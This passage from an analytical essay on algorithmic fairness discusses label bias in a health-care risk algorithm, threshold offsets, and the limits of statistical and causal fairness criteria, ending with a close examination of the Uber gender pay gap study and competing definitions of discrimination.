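The error arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients have less access to care, so less is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Across the sample, Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, the error lies in the first bracket, D(g) − D(f), because the designers picked the wrong outcome to predict.

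To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer programme. According to NIHCM, an American health-care foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to the trade publication HealthExec. Bias here means the extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with white patients at the same score. Both results concern who would get help. Whether that help would make them healthier depends on whether the health systems are right to assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

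Changing the target is a model-level intervention, since the programme, its budget and the number of places stay the same. But the reason for the change came from outside the model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that such models predict costs equally well for Black and white patients, so a check on cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers needed medical records and had to know that access to care was unequal. The same paper tests a tool that compares possible targets, and reports that about 1,000 patients are enough for it to pick the least biased of three, though someone still has to think of the right target and collect the data.

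The new target may have a milder form of the old problem. A chronic condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are. The choice of inputs can cause a similar problem, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* investigates using the same case. Adding an input such as distance from a clinic could make a prediction of cost more accurate but a worse guide to illness.

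In other cases it is unclear which target is right. Coots and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many years of life a lung cancer scan would add. This target seems better than cancer risk alone because it measures how much patients gain. But Black Americans have shorter lives on average, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and geography, so the model may predict a smaller gain for them. Even if that prediction is correct, using it would give people less care because their circumstances shorten their lives.

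### Making up for earlier injustice

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She argues that decision-makers have a reason to avoid adding to an earlier injustice, even if they had no part in it. In the loan example, bad schooling has already lowered the second group's earnings. When the bank denies its members loans because of the resulting risk, it adds to that harm.

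Under Hellman's argument, a bank is responsible for using the effects of an injustice as its ground for refusing people, even if it objects that it didn't underfund the schools. A more serious objection is that almost any selection on skill, health or wealth compounds some injustice, so a strict ban would rule out most lending and hiring. Hellman avoids this by treating the compounding of injustice as a reason to weigh against others, not as a prohibition. The sociologist Jenny Davis and two colleagues went further in 2021 and proposed "algorithmic reparation", under which designers would build systems to repair past harm to marginalised groups and abandon systems that can't be made to do so.

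The simplest offset is a lower threshold. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold for the second group from the break-even point of 86 percent to 80 percent and makes 100 extra loans, spread evenly over that range. About 83 of the new borrowers repay and 17 default, so at six units per default the bank has a net loss of 19 units. The 83 get loans they would otherwise have missed, but the 17 face fees and a damaged credit record, so the policy also harms some members of the group it is meant to help.

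Offsetting works best with accurate scores, because the extra loans then go to the people most likely to repay among those the bank used to refuse. If the scores are poor, more of the loans go to people who will default. A college can do the same by ranking each group separately and admitting the best applicants from each list. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a model lets the institution see what it gives up by doing this. They compare losing 1 percent of productivity to avoid a 10 percent fall in minority hiring with losing 10 percent of productivity to avoid a 1 percent fall. Many people would accept the first trade and refuse the second, but managers who hire by instinct don't have these figures.

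This brings the two views closer than they first appear. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that a society might choose different thresholds for different groups, such as a higher threshold for detaining single parents. They object to distorting the risk estimate or choosing thresholds to equalise an error rate. A bank that keeps its scores accurate and openly lowers a threshold to offset bad schooling does neither. The remaining dispute is over whether the bank has the standing to make that choice and who should pay for it.

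Group membership is also a rough guide to who suffered the injustice. The lower threshold applies to a member of the second group who went to an excellent school but not to a member of the first group who went to a terrible one. The bank could base the threshold on schooling or neighbourhood instead. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine two college applicants who both scored 1,100 on a test, one from a rich Chicago suburb and one from a poor neighbourhood with a high murder rate. If the poorer student would go on to earn better grades, an accurate model with the right inputs will rank that student higher without an offset. If the two would earn the same grades, only an offset would favour the poorer student. The case for it must rest on what the student has had to overcome, or on the long-run effects of admitting more students like them, which are hard to predict.

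Uber's pay formula is a harder case for the accuracy-first view, because the formula predicted nothing and so had no target to correct. A simple offset, paying women about 6 percent more per trip, would have closed the gap in average hourly pay if the law allowed it and drivers didn't change their behaviour. But every woman would have received the bonus, including those who drove fast and worked near the bars, while a man who lived in a poorly paid part of the city and stayed close to home to look after his children would have got nothing.

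## The case that unfairness cannot be diagnosed within the model

Anyone who wants to offset an injustice has to find it first. Critics of model-level intervention argue that nobody can do this from a model's data alone, however good the statistics are. Their argument has three premises:

1. A statistical fairness criterion depends only on the joint distribution of features, group, outcome and prediction, meaning how often each combination of them occurs.
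2. Two societies can produce the same joint distribution, one through free choice and the other through exclusion.
3. Whether a gap between groups is unjust depends on how it arose.

If all three are true, no statistical criterion can show whether a gap is unjust.

### Two towns with the same records

Imagine two towns, each with one bank. In both, 100 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group apply for loans. The bank knows each applicant's group and whether they have steady or seasonal work:

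| | Steady work | Of whom would repay | Seasonal work | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 56 | 20 | 4 |
| Minority | 40 | 28 | 60 | 12 |

In every group, steady workers repay 70 percent of the time and seasonal workers 20 percent. If a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank approves everyone with steady work and refuses everyone else.

In the open town, anyone can get a steady job, but many in the minority prefer to fish for half the year and have the other half free. In the closed town, members of the minority want steady jobs, but employers refuse to hire them.

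Both banks approve 80 majority applicants and 40 minority applicants, which violates demographic parity. Among people who would repay, both approve 93 percent of the majority and 70 percent of the minority, which violates equalized odds. Both banks' scores are calibrated, because 0.7 and 0.2 are the right probabilities in each group. Any other criterion that uses only these records will give the same result for both banks.

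Hardt and colleagues made this point in 2016, in the paper that introduced equalized odds. They call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction. They made equalized odds oblivious to avoid subjective judgments about particular features, but they also constructed two scenarios to show the limits of such criteria.

The group A and the outcome Y are each 1 or −1, and Y = 1 is the good outcome. In the profiling scenario, 88 percent of group 1 and 12 percent of group −1 have the good outcome. A feature X, such as a person's financial activity, equals Y plus random noise. The most accurate score is R = A + X, so if two people from different groups have the same X, the one in group −1 gets a lower score. In the wealth scenario, the groups differ in wealth W, and a person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth. The most accurate score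 is R = W, which does not use group membership.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that A, Y and R have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. In each, the odds of a good outcome at score r are e^(2r) for either group, and subtracting A from the score achieves equalized odds. This correction removes the profiling in the profiling scenario and leaves X, but in the wealth scenario it makes the score depend on group membership when it didn't before, which they call "corrective discrimination".

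Their scenarios contrast profiling with wealth, not free choice with exclusion, but the same reasoning applies. They concluded that meeting their criterion doesn't prove a model fair and violating it doesn't prove a model unfair. A violation is a reason to investigate. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter in the textbook that Hardt later wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, extends this to every test, holding that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness.

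### Testing the premises

One well-known criterion doesn't fit the first premise. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly, using a measure of similarity that suits the task. Someone who knew about the closed town's employers could count a seasonal worker from the minority as similar to a steady worker from the majority. But that knowledge would come from the person who chose the measure, not from the bank's records. Hardt and colleagues add that a suitable measure can be hard to find.

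The second premise seems easier to attack, since the bank could collect more data. Records of job applications would probably reveal the refusals in the closed town. But someone has to suspect the employers before asking for their records, and people who expect a refusal may stop applying, leaving no refusals to record. Hardt and colleagues point out that even full access to the features helps little without assumptions about what the features mean or what causes what.

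Some causes are also too old to appear in any lender's data. *A broader view of discrimination* describes research on the Jesuit missions among the Guaraní people of South America, which closed in 1767 and 1768. About 250 years later, literacy is 10 to 15 percent higher and incomes 10 percent higher in areas closer to a former mission. A bank there would see that some applicants earn more, but its files would contain no record of the missions.

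People can reject the third premise for opposite reasons, neither of which depends on the towns' histories. Someone who thinks a bank owes applicants only an accurate estimate will call both banks fair, while someone who thinks all groups should end up equally well off will object to the gap in both towns.

The first of these positions only postpones the problem. If dealing with social inequality is the government's job, as accuracy-first writers say, the government has to know which kind of town it governs, and it can't learn that from the bank's records. It needs to know because it should act against the employers in the closed town but probably leave the fishers in the open town alone.

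The argument succeeds, but its conclusion is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. Statistics can't show whether the gap that existed before the model is unjust, but they can still show a lot about what the model adds to it, as Kleinberg and colleagues' formula does once someone has chosen the true outcome.

### Adding causes to the data

Because the same data can come from different causes, some researchers model the causes with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the method, illustrates it with a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. Within departments, though, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher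 one. Women were more likely to apply to departments with many applicants for each place.

Pearl's graph has one arrow from sex straight to admission. A second path runs from sex to the choice of department and from there to admission. With S for sex, D for department and M for admission, two equations describe it:

D = f(S)

M = g(S, D)

The direct effect of sex is the change in M when S changes and D stays fixed. Suppose everyone had to apply to the mathematics department, first with "male" on every form and then with "female". The difference between the two admission rates would be the direct effect in that department. Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. Other researchers let the designer decide which paths are unfair and then disable those paths.

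This approach can distinguish the two towns only if the graph is detailed enough. A graph that runs from group to type of work to repayment is the same in both. Someone has to add why group affects type of work, which is a preference for fishing in the open town and employers' refusals in the closed one.

Even then, the arrows only show what causes what. A person still has to decide that a path through preferences is acceptable and a path through refusals isn't. That may be easy in these two towns, but it would be harder in a third town where members of the minority fish because they saw employers turn their parents away and so never thought of applying.

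Berkeley resembles the third town. *A broader view of discrimination* quotes the original researchers, who believed that women's upbringing and education had steered them towards crowded and poorly funded fields. If they were right, the path through choice of department carried an earlier unfairness into the university. Whether Berkeley was responsible for that unfairness is a moral question, and the answer depends partly on who decided how many places each department had. The paths from gender to pay in the Uber study raise the same question.

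Causal graphs are still worth drawing because two people who disagree about Berkeley's admissions can point to the arrow in dispute, which they can't do with a table of admission rates.

### Whether gender can be a single cause

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection to causal graphs, which assume modularity, the idea that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Working out the effect of sex with department held fixed requires this assumption. But the assumption also implies that sex is an individual trait whose meaning would stay the same even if its effects changed.

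Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. In a society where people associate mathematics with men, part of being a woman is being seen as less suited to mathematics. The relation is constitutive rather than causal, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule but don't cause it.

They compare sex with religion. A causal graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. One person can skip Mass and remain Catholic. But if every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturday instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else, and nobody could assume employers would treat Catholics as they do now.

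Their main argument explains why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but attached earlobes have no wider social meaning, and people who have them don't meet the same treatment elsewhere. Sex is different because schools, employers and families also sort people by it. The graph represents these patterns as indirect effects. An analyst who removes them to isolate the direct effect therefore removes what made the direct effect discriminatory.

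The same difficulty comes up in field experiments. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes one in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 American dealerships. The researchers matched the testers on age and education, gave them similar clothes and rental cars, and had them follow a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. But the researchers didn't try to match accents. If accent is part of what race means to a car dealer, they were right not to, but the same reasoning might count against matching clothes and behaviour. Strict matching probably gives a lower bound on discrimination, because it excludes dealers' responses to the traits it equalises.

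This argument is convincing against defining discrimination as the direct effect of sex or race, but weaker against causal methods in general. For example, a journal can hide authors' names from its reviewers and compare how many papers by women it accepts before and after. This changes the reviewing procedure and uses gender only to sort the results, so nobody has to imagine the same author with a different gender. Many practical questions about fairness likewise ask what would happen if an organisation changed a rule.

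Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to diagram what makes up a social category, but they accept that a moral theory would still be needed to determine which ways of acting on that category are wrong. Their earlobe example also relies on a particular view of discrimination. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it involves judging people by irrelevant traits would say that the admissions officer wronged the applicants in the same way, only on a smaller scale.

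### What happens after the prediction

Besides some information about the past, the records leave out what a decision does to people. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that the usual methods examine a single decision point and ignore what comes before and after it.

Green imagines a court with a perfect risk tool. The tool would satisfy equalized odds, but it would also send a larger share of Black defendants to jail, because past and present discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that produce more crime. Detention then makes a conviction more likely and a later job less likely. Green argues that the incompatibility between fairness criteria becomes so troubling only when a trait that counts against people is more common in an oppressed group and the decision punishes those who have it.

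The lung cancer scans show why the second condition matters. Black patients were more likely than white patients to exceed the risk threshold there too, but exceeding it led to a useful scan. A table of predictions and outcomes would look the same whether a high score led to jail or to a free ride to court, so much of what makes the jail tool objectionable is missing from its data.

Accuracy-first writers can account for part of this. Corbett-Davies and Goel's threshold for detention already includes the harm of detaining someone, and a court could give that harm more weight to cover lost jobs. Green cites research finding that detention prevents some crime in the short run but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. If that is right, the benefit in their formula is much smaller than it appears, and the threshold should be far higher. But the court would learn this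 by following people after their release, not by checking the scores.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) draw attention to the people who use a model. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. This habit, called abstraction, lets them reuse the same code for loans and bail. Selbst and colleagues think applying abstraction to fairness is a mistake, because they regard fairness as a property of a whole court or workplace rather than of the software inside it.

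A tool can meet a fairness criterion while the decisions people make with it violate that criterion. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 20 of every 100 defendants in each racial group. If judges follow that recommendation for 18 of the Black defendants and 12 of the white ones, the court's decisions violate demographic parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it. Judges may also decide differently once they have the tool. They may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or give more weight to the danger a defendant poses because that is what it measures. A tool that works well in one court may not suit another, where judges and local concerns differ.

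Selbst and colleagues also give a legal version of the identical-data argument. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason usually doesn't, though the outcome is the same. Under American disparate impact law, which covers neutral practices that harm a protected group, regulators do start with a statistic, looking for a selection rate below 80 percent of another group's. But the employer can then show that the practice is necessary for the job, and the worker can reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less harmful alternative. Computer scientists who turned the 80 percent rule into a fairness criterion left out these later steps.

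### Who decides what counts as fair

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that researchers look for the problem inside the model because they have copied a habit from American courts. The courts have tended to treat discrimination as the misconduct of identifiable people, so victims have to trace the harm they suffered to a specific culprit. In work on algorithms, researchers look for "bad data" or "bad algorithms" instead, and treat any harm that can't be traced to a faulty part as outside their responsibility.

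Hoffmann also criticises checking one trait at a time. Suppose a lender gets equal numbers of applications from Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It approves 30 percent of Black women and white men, and 70 percent of Black men and white women. The approval rate is 50 percent for each race and each gender, so checking race and gender separately reveals no disparity. A designer can solve this within the model by checking every combination. Hoffmann accepts that as an improvement but says it doesn't explain how the categories came to be ranked.

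Another of Hoffmann's points applies directly to equalized odds. A wealthy person whom a model wrongly flags often has the time and money to contest the decision, while a poor person may not. Two groups can therefore have the same error rate but suffer very different amounts of harm, which is a serious weakness in any criterion that only counts errors.

The deeper complaint is about power. Hoffmann argues that fairness research focuses on who gets loans, jobs and other goods, and neglects who sets the standards. Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) give an example from education in *Beyond "Fairness"*. Older American standardised tests asked about polo and regattas, and test designers responded by checking that questions were equally hard for students of equal estimated ability in every group. According to Madaio and colleagues, this check did not address how ability was defined or whether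 students wanted to be ranked by it.

Selbst and colleagues apply the point to their own field. Companies that build risk tools and academics who study them influence which definition of fairness becomes standard, but the defendants the tools score usually have little say. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which takes a structural approach to equal opportunity, cites two other papers on these themes: Kasirzadeh's 2022 paper on structural injustice, which draws on feminist political philosophy, and Kasy and Abebe's 2021 paper on fairness, equality and power.

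The two-towns argument concerns what anyone can learn from a set of records. It would hold even if everyone affected had an equal vote on the model, because a vote wouldn't reveal why defendants' risks differ. The critique from power concerns who chooses what to do with the records. Someone would have to make that choice even if the records were complete, and a full history of defendants' risks wouldn't give them a vote.

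### Replies to the argument

Defenders of model-level intervention can answer that unfairness can be remedied within the model even if its cause cannot be diagnosed there. Hardt and colleagues supply some evidence from 301,536 American credit scores. A lender using the same threshold for every race would earn 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would repay would find it much harder to qualify than white applicants who would repay. Thresholds that equalise approval rates among people who would repay would earn 92.8 percent. The lender could adopt them without knowing why the groups' scores differ. It would also have a reason to improve its predictions for the groups it predicts badly, because its uncertainty about them would reduce its profit under this rule.

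The reply is right that a bank needn't wait for a full history, but the choice of remedy often depends on the cause. In either town, a bank that kept lending to all the steady workers could approve 93 percent of the minority's repayers only by also lending to about 47 of the 60 seasonal workers, about 37 of whom would default. The closed town has a better remedy, which is for employers to hire the minority at the same rate as the majority. If steady work is what enables people to repay, 60 members of each group would then repay and the gap would close. That remedy would not help in the open town, where the jobs are already available.

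Remedying a gap requires knowing its cause, but not deciding whether the gap is discrimination. *A broader view of discrimination* argues that research on how gaps arise is most valuable because it suggests what to change even while people disagree about definitions. Uber, for example, could make it easier for drivers to report harassment whether or not anyone calls the pay gap discriminatory.

The two-towns argument does not imply that every disparity is unfair, because it depends on the open town being possible, and the gap in that town is not an injustice. Green also keeps the standard criteria for cases where a disparity neither reflects a social hierarchy nor makes one worse.

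The worry applies more strongly to some of the wider critiques. Green expects that high-stakes decisions will often involve a hierarchy, and doesn't offer a precise test for when one is absent. If critics also hold that no preference formed in an unequal society is free, hardly any real place could count as an open town. Every gap would be unjust by definition, and investigating how a particular one arose would have little point. Critics who want to avoid this need to say what evidence would persuade them that a gap is innocent. Records of people turning down good jobs they could easily have taken would be a reasonable start.

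Engineers may also complain that the critique leaves them little to do, and *A broader view of discrimination* does say that only a small fraction of possible interventions are technical fixes. Selbst and colleagues add that sometimes the right decision is not to build the tool. They call it impossible to model the whole of society, and suggest that designers instead model at least one social element along with the technical one, such as how judges respond to a score.

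This advice is modest, and it doesn't specify which social element to pick. An engineer who tested a bail tool on judges' actual decisions would catch the court that jails 18 Black defendants and 12 white ones. The test wouldn't show why the defendants' risks differed before they reached the court. To learn that, the engineer would need to work with people who study policing, housing and schools, and courts that buy risk tools rarely pay for such research.

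## Whether a fully explained pay gap can still be discrimination

Experience, location and driving speed account for almost all of the gap in hourly pay between men and women who drove for Uber in Chicago. Cook and colleagues interpret all three as results of drivers' preferences. In their textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept these statistics but argue that all three factors "can plausibly be interpreted as discrimination".

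Members of the public have also read the study as evidence both for and against discrimination. In the January 2018 draft, Cook and colleagues wrote that the entire gap "is caused by three factors", and that year the blog Marginal Revolution reported the finding that neither the app nor riders discriminated outright. But a courier quoted in Wright's *Apps, algorithms and women* (2025), an article for a British trade union federation, cites the same 7 percent gap as evidence that Uber's system discriminates against women. The courier is wrong if the claim is that the algorithm in the study used gender. Whether the gap is discriminatory in some other sense depends on the definition of discrimination.

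### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

In a 2025 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bohren and colleagues define three terms. They imagine a decision-maker who sees a person's group g and a signal s, meaning other facts about the person, and then follows a rule A(g, s). The researcher chooses a qualification, meaning the respect in which the people being compared are alike.

- Direct discrimination occurs when the rule treats a man and a woman with the same signal differently: A(man, s) ≠ A(woman, s).
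- Total discrimination occurs when equally qualified men and women face different distributions of outcomes, for whatever reason.
- Systemic discrimination is the difference that would remain if the decision-maker applied one group's rule to everyone. It arises because equally qualified men and women reach the decision with different signals.

At Uber, the rule is the pay formula together with the algorithm that assigned trips, and the signal is whatever affects a driver's pay, such as where and how fast they drive. Neither part of the rule used gender, so Uber's pay involved no direct discrimination. Any total discrimination must be systemic, and its size depends on the qualification. The regressions that Cook and colleagues ran for Chicago give a figure for each choice:

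| What the drivers being compared have in common, besides the week | How much more men earn per hour (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 3.56 |
| Speed | 2.56 |
| Hours and places of work | 2.20 |
| Experience | 1.38 |
| Hours, places and speed | 1.06 |
| Hours, places and experience | 0.85 |
| Speed and experience | 0.16 |
| All of these | −0.18 |

The economists base their conclusion on the last row. Someone who thinks harassment cut women's careers short would let experience differ between men and women and use 1.06 percent, while someone who thinks society punishes women for driving fast would let speed differ and use 0.85 percent. Bohren and colleagues cite the Uber study as an example of research that counts preferences as part of the qualification, and so excludes whatever shaped those preferences from its measure of discrimination.

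Location accounts for 28 percent of the gap in the decomposition, although the figure of 0.16 percent makes it look unimportant. Experienced drivers have learned where to drive, so comparing drivers with equal experience also removes much of the difference in location. When the regression omits hours and locations, the extra pay associated with long experience nearly doubles.

None of these figures shows whether the gap is unjust. If drivers need nothing in common to count as equally qualified, the definition treats every difference in pay as total discrimination, even one that arose only because women enjoyed driving more slowly. Deciding which factors count as qualifications requires a separate argument about what shaped each one.

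### How a control can hide discrimination

Suppose a ride-hailing platform pays drivers $20 an hour until they have completed 1,000 trips and $22 after that, because by then they know the job. Many women quit early because passengers harass them, so experienced drivers account for 60 percent of the hours men work but only 30 percent of the hours women work. Men average $21.20 an hour and women $20.60.

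If harassment drives women to leave before they gain much experience, a regression that controls for experience can show no pay gap, because it compares new men with new women and experienced men with experienced women. The control removes the part of the gap that harassment produced. Economists call experience a "bad control" in this case because discrimination has changed it. The regression would also show no gap if the women had left for better jobs, so the result can't show which explanation is correct.

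Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment with hiring managers, described in the 2023 version of their paper, that shows how much discrimination such a control can hide. It built on an earlier study in which Black applicants for entry-level jobs got less far than equally qualified white applicants. The managers rated résumés with white or Black names. When both had the work history typical of white applicants, the managers rated them about equally, so a researcher who controlled for work history would have found almost no discrimination. When the résumés with Black names instead had the thinner work history that earlier discrimination would have produced, the managers rated them about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than those with white names. The managers knew how the difference in work history had arisen.

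Another of their experiments is closer to the Uber case. Participants in two randomly assigned groups chose how much effort to put in, and two companies paid them for it. One company paid one group less for the same effort, while the other treated both groups alike. Members of the underpaid group put in less effort, so they also earned less from the company that treated them fairly. If women drive less because they expect trouble from passengers, a gender-blind pay formula will carry that disadvantage into their pay in the same way. The experimenters knew who had been mistreated, but researchers can't tell this from Uber's pay records.

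Hours of work can raise the same problem as experience. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed 152 women and 484 men who do online tasks for AI companies. Over three months, the women earned an average of $49 and the men $54. The women worked 11.5 hours a week and the men 12.7, so dividing earnings by hours removes almost the whole gap. But 51 percent of the women checked for new tasks more than once a day, compared with 38 percent of the men, so perhaps the women wanted more work than they could find. The survey found no significant gender difference in working patterns, so the example only illustrates how hours can explain a pay gap without showing whether discrimination caused the difference in hours.

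Controls are still useful because they show that Uber paid men and women in Chicago about the same for the same work, which can't be inferred from the 3.56 percent figure alone. But they don't explain why men and women did different work.

### Why women leave

Women made up 27 percent of all drivers in the Uber study but only 19 percent of those active in an average week, largely because they quit sooner. *A broader view of discrimination* points out that men outnumbered women by 2.7 to one, a far larger disparity than the 7 percent gap in hourly pay. It argues that if riders mistreat women, the effect should be clearest in who quits. The economists tested whether riders cancelled on women more often, but not whether harassment drove women off the platform.

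There is good evidence that women drivers face harassment. In *Brush it Off*, Ma, Rivera and colleagues (2022) object that the Uber study "seems to suggest that the pay gap is caused by women themselves". They interviewed 20 women in the United States and Canada who worked for ride-hailing, delivery and home-service platforms, and who often ignored harassment for fear of losing access to work. UBC's *Delay and deflect*, an article about the same research, explains that platforms favour drivers with high ratings, so a driver who confronts a passenger can lose later jobs. Confrontation may not stop the abuse either. Crowley (2025), in *Resist, Remedy, or Retaliate?*, analysed 47 incidents of sexual abuse reported by 25 women drivers, and found that passengers most often carried on after being confronted.

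These studies offer little evidence about why women quit. Ma and colleagues gave priority to workers with long histories on the platforms, so they mostly heard from women who had stayed. Wright says most women leave the trade because of safety concerns, low pay and lack of protection, but gives no figures on their reasons. The union president quoted in the article also mentions childcare and the lack of toilets.

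It is also unclear whether passengers harass women more than men. *Is ride-hailing in Los Angeles really a non-gendered and flexible occupation?* (Gurbuz, 2021) surveyed 160 women and 240 men who drove in the city. More than half of each group had experienced sexual harassment at work, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Women were more afraid of harassment, of driving after dark and of driving in certain areas.

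If men suffer as much harassment as women and stay, harassment alone can't explain why more women leave. But the survey counted drivers who had ever been harassed and didn't measure how often or how badly. If women in Los Angeles drove fewer hours than men, as they did in the Uber data, an equal share of men and women harassed would imply that women faced more harassment per hour. In interviews, men were more confident that they could defend themselves, while most women doubted that they could protect themselves or get help from the company. The same incident might therefore make a woman quit but not a man.

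Women can also be at a disadvantage on platforms for remote work. In *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work*, Kim, Sawyer and Dunn (2025) followed 105 freelancers on one such platform, Upwork, between 2019 and 2024. They found persistent gender disparities that influenced the freelancers' long-term careers. Clients can harass freelancers online, but physical danger can't be the main reason for these disparities. The researchers describe a "platform-mediated motherhood penalty", which fits the Uber economists' view that women have more demands on their time.

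Even if harassment explained all of women's shortage of experience, that shortage would account for only about a quarter of the hourly pay gap. Experience accounts for 36 percent of the gap, or 1.3 percentage points, but about 30 percent of its apparent benefit reflects which drivers stay. Removing that share leaves roughly 0.9 points. Harassment could reduce women's total income far more, because a woman who quits loses all her later earnings from Uber, which a comparison of hourly pay doesn't count.

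Public data can't show how many women leave because of harassment. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found no source with a full count of assaults on drivers and passengers. Uber, Lyft and the smaller company HopSkipDrive declined to share unpublished data, and as of June 2026 none had published assault counts for any year after 2022. Older figures show that drivers are often the victims. Uber counted 5,981 reports of sexual assault in 2017 and 2018, and riders were 45 percent of the people accused, according to Good Morning America, though some of those riders were accused of assaulting other riders.

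Uber could check whether women who report harassment quit sooner than similar women who don't. But this would miss women who were harassed and didn't report it. A better test would use a change that makes harassment less likely. GAO reports that two major companies now let women drivers and riders ask to be matched with each other. If a company introduced this feature in some cities before others, researchers could see whether women's attrition fell relative to men's. They would have to account for any change in waiting times, since longer waits could also make drivers quit.

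### Whether avoiding danger is a preference

Cook and colleagues define preferences as best choices under constraints, so even a woman who avoids a bar district because she fears assault counts as acting on a preference. The definition is harmless in itself, but under it, showing that a pay gap comes from preferences doesn't show that the gap is free of discrimination.

Suppose driving near bars pays $3 an hour more than driving elsewhere. A man would pay $1 an hour to avoid the trouble he expects there, so he goes and is $2 an hour better off. A woman would pay $5 an hour to avoid the trouble she expects, so she stays away. She earns $3 an hour less than he does, but going would leave her $2 an hour worse off. Records of where they drive would be the same whether they mind danger equally and she faces more of it, or they face the same danger and she minds it more.

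The compensating differential for driving near bars doesn't remove the problem. The extra pay has to rise only until enough drivers are willing to go there, and about 70 percent of Chicago's drivers were men. If women face a higher risk, pay that attracts enough men may still be too low to make the work worthwhile for women.

Uber's own account of sexual violence supports the view that women face a constraint that men mostly don't. Nilles (2025), the company's head of safety for the Americas, writes in *Uber's record on safety is clear* that more than half of American women have experienced sexual violence and that the problem "persists across all parts of life". That is a reason not to hold Uber solely responsible, but it is also close to what *A broader view of discrimination* calls structural discrimination, where women carry a greater burden in society and the platform turns it into lower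 pay.

But the chapter wrongly attributes the location difference almost entirely to women living in safer areas and driving near home. In Chicago, more women drivers lived near high-crime areas, and women made a larger share of the trips there. So women drivers as a group were not accepting lower pay in return for living and working in safer areas, and many had both lower pay and more crime around them. This weakens the claim that safety explains where women drive, but it strengthens the claim that unequal neighbourhoods matter.

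The role of neighbourhoods also needs explaining, since men and women usually live in the same parts of a city. In the areas studied, there were on average 0.90 men for every adult woman, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Among Uber drivers living nearby, there were 2.28 men for every woman, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Relative to its average, the ratio varied almost twice as much among drivers as among residents. This suggests the effect of where drivers live depends heavily on who signs up in each neighbourhood. Women in poorer areas may have had fewer alternatives to driving, which would point to unequal opportunity, but the study didn't investigate this.

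Later accounts sometimes add reasons that are not in the data. *Gender and Digital Platform Work During Turbulent Times* (2026) says the study found constraints related to safety and "the need to work close to one's family". The economists knew where drivers lived, but not whether they had families or needed to be near them.

UBC says women gave up profitable weekend and evening work. That may be true of the women interviewed, but women in the Uber data drove more than men on weekend afternoons, and their choice of hours slightly favoured them overall once other factors were held fixed. The effect of women's hours may have changed since. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, found that late-evening and overnight driving in Chicago paid more per hour between 2018 and 2023, as did driving in the centre and near the airports.

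To find out whether women avoid bar districts because they face more danger there, Uber could compare incident reports per trip for men and women in the same places at the same hours. It could also offer randomly chosen drivers different bonuses for working there and see how much more women needed to accept. If women needed a larger bonus and faced a higher risk, danger would be a likely explanation. If the risks were equal, researchers would still have to ask whether an incident did women more harm.

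### Whether faster driving is a preference, a penalty or worse service

*A broader view of discrimination* accuses the economists of taking an "essentialist" view of speed, as if men were faster by nature. This criticism is only partly fair. Cook and colleagues cite research finding that men are more tolerant of risk and more aggressive, but they don't claim the difference is innate. Their definition of preferences leaves room for upbringing and social pressure, though they don't examine either.

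The chapter suggests that riders might give lower ratings to women who drive as fast as men, because American society may penalise women for seeming aggressive. The published evidence gives this little support. Men's and women's average ratings are statistically indistinguishable, and ratings rise slightly with speed when other factors are held fixed.

But neither result rules out a penalty for women who drive fast. Men made 87 percent of the trips in the national data, so the overall link between speed and ratings mostly reflects how riders respond to men. Women who expected a penalty might also slow down, which would keep their ratings up. Uber could test for the penalty by estimating the link between speed and ratings separately for women. If women's ratings fell with speed while men's rose, that would strongly support the chapter's argument.

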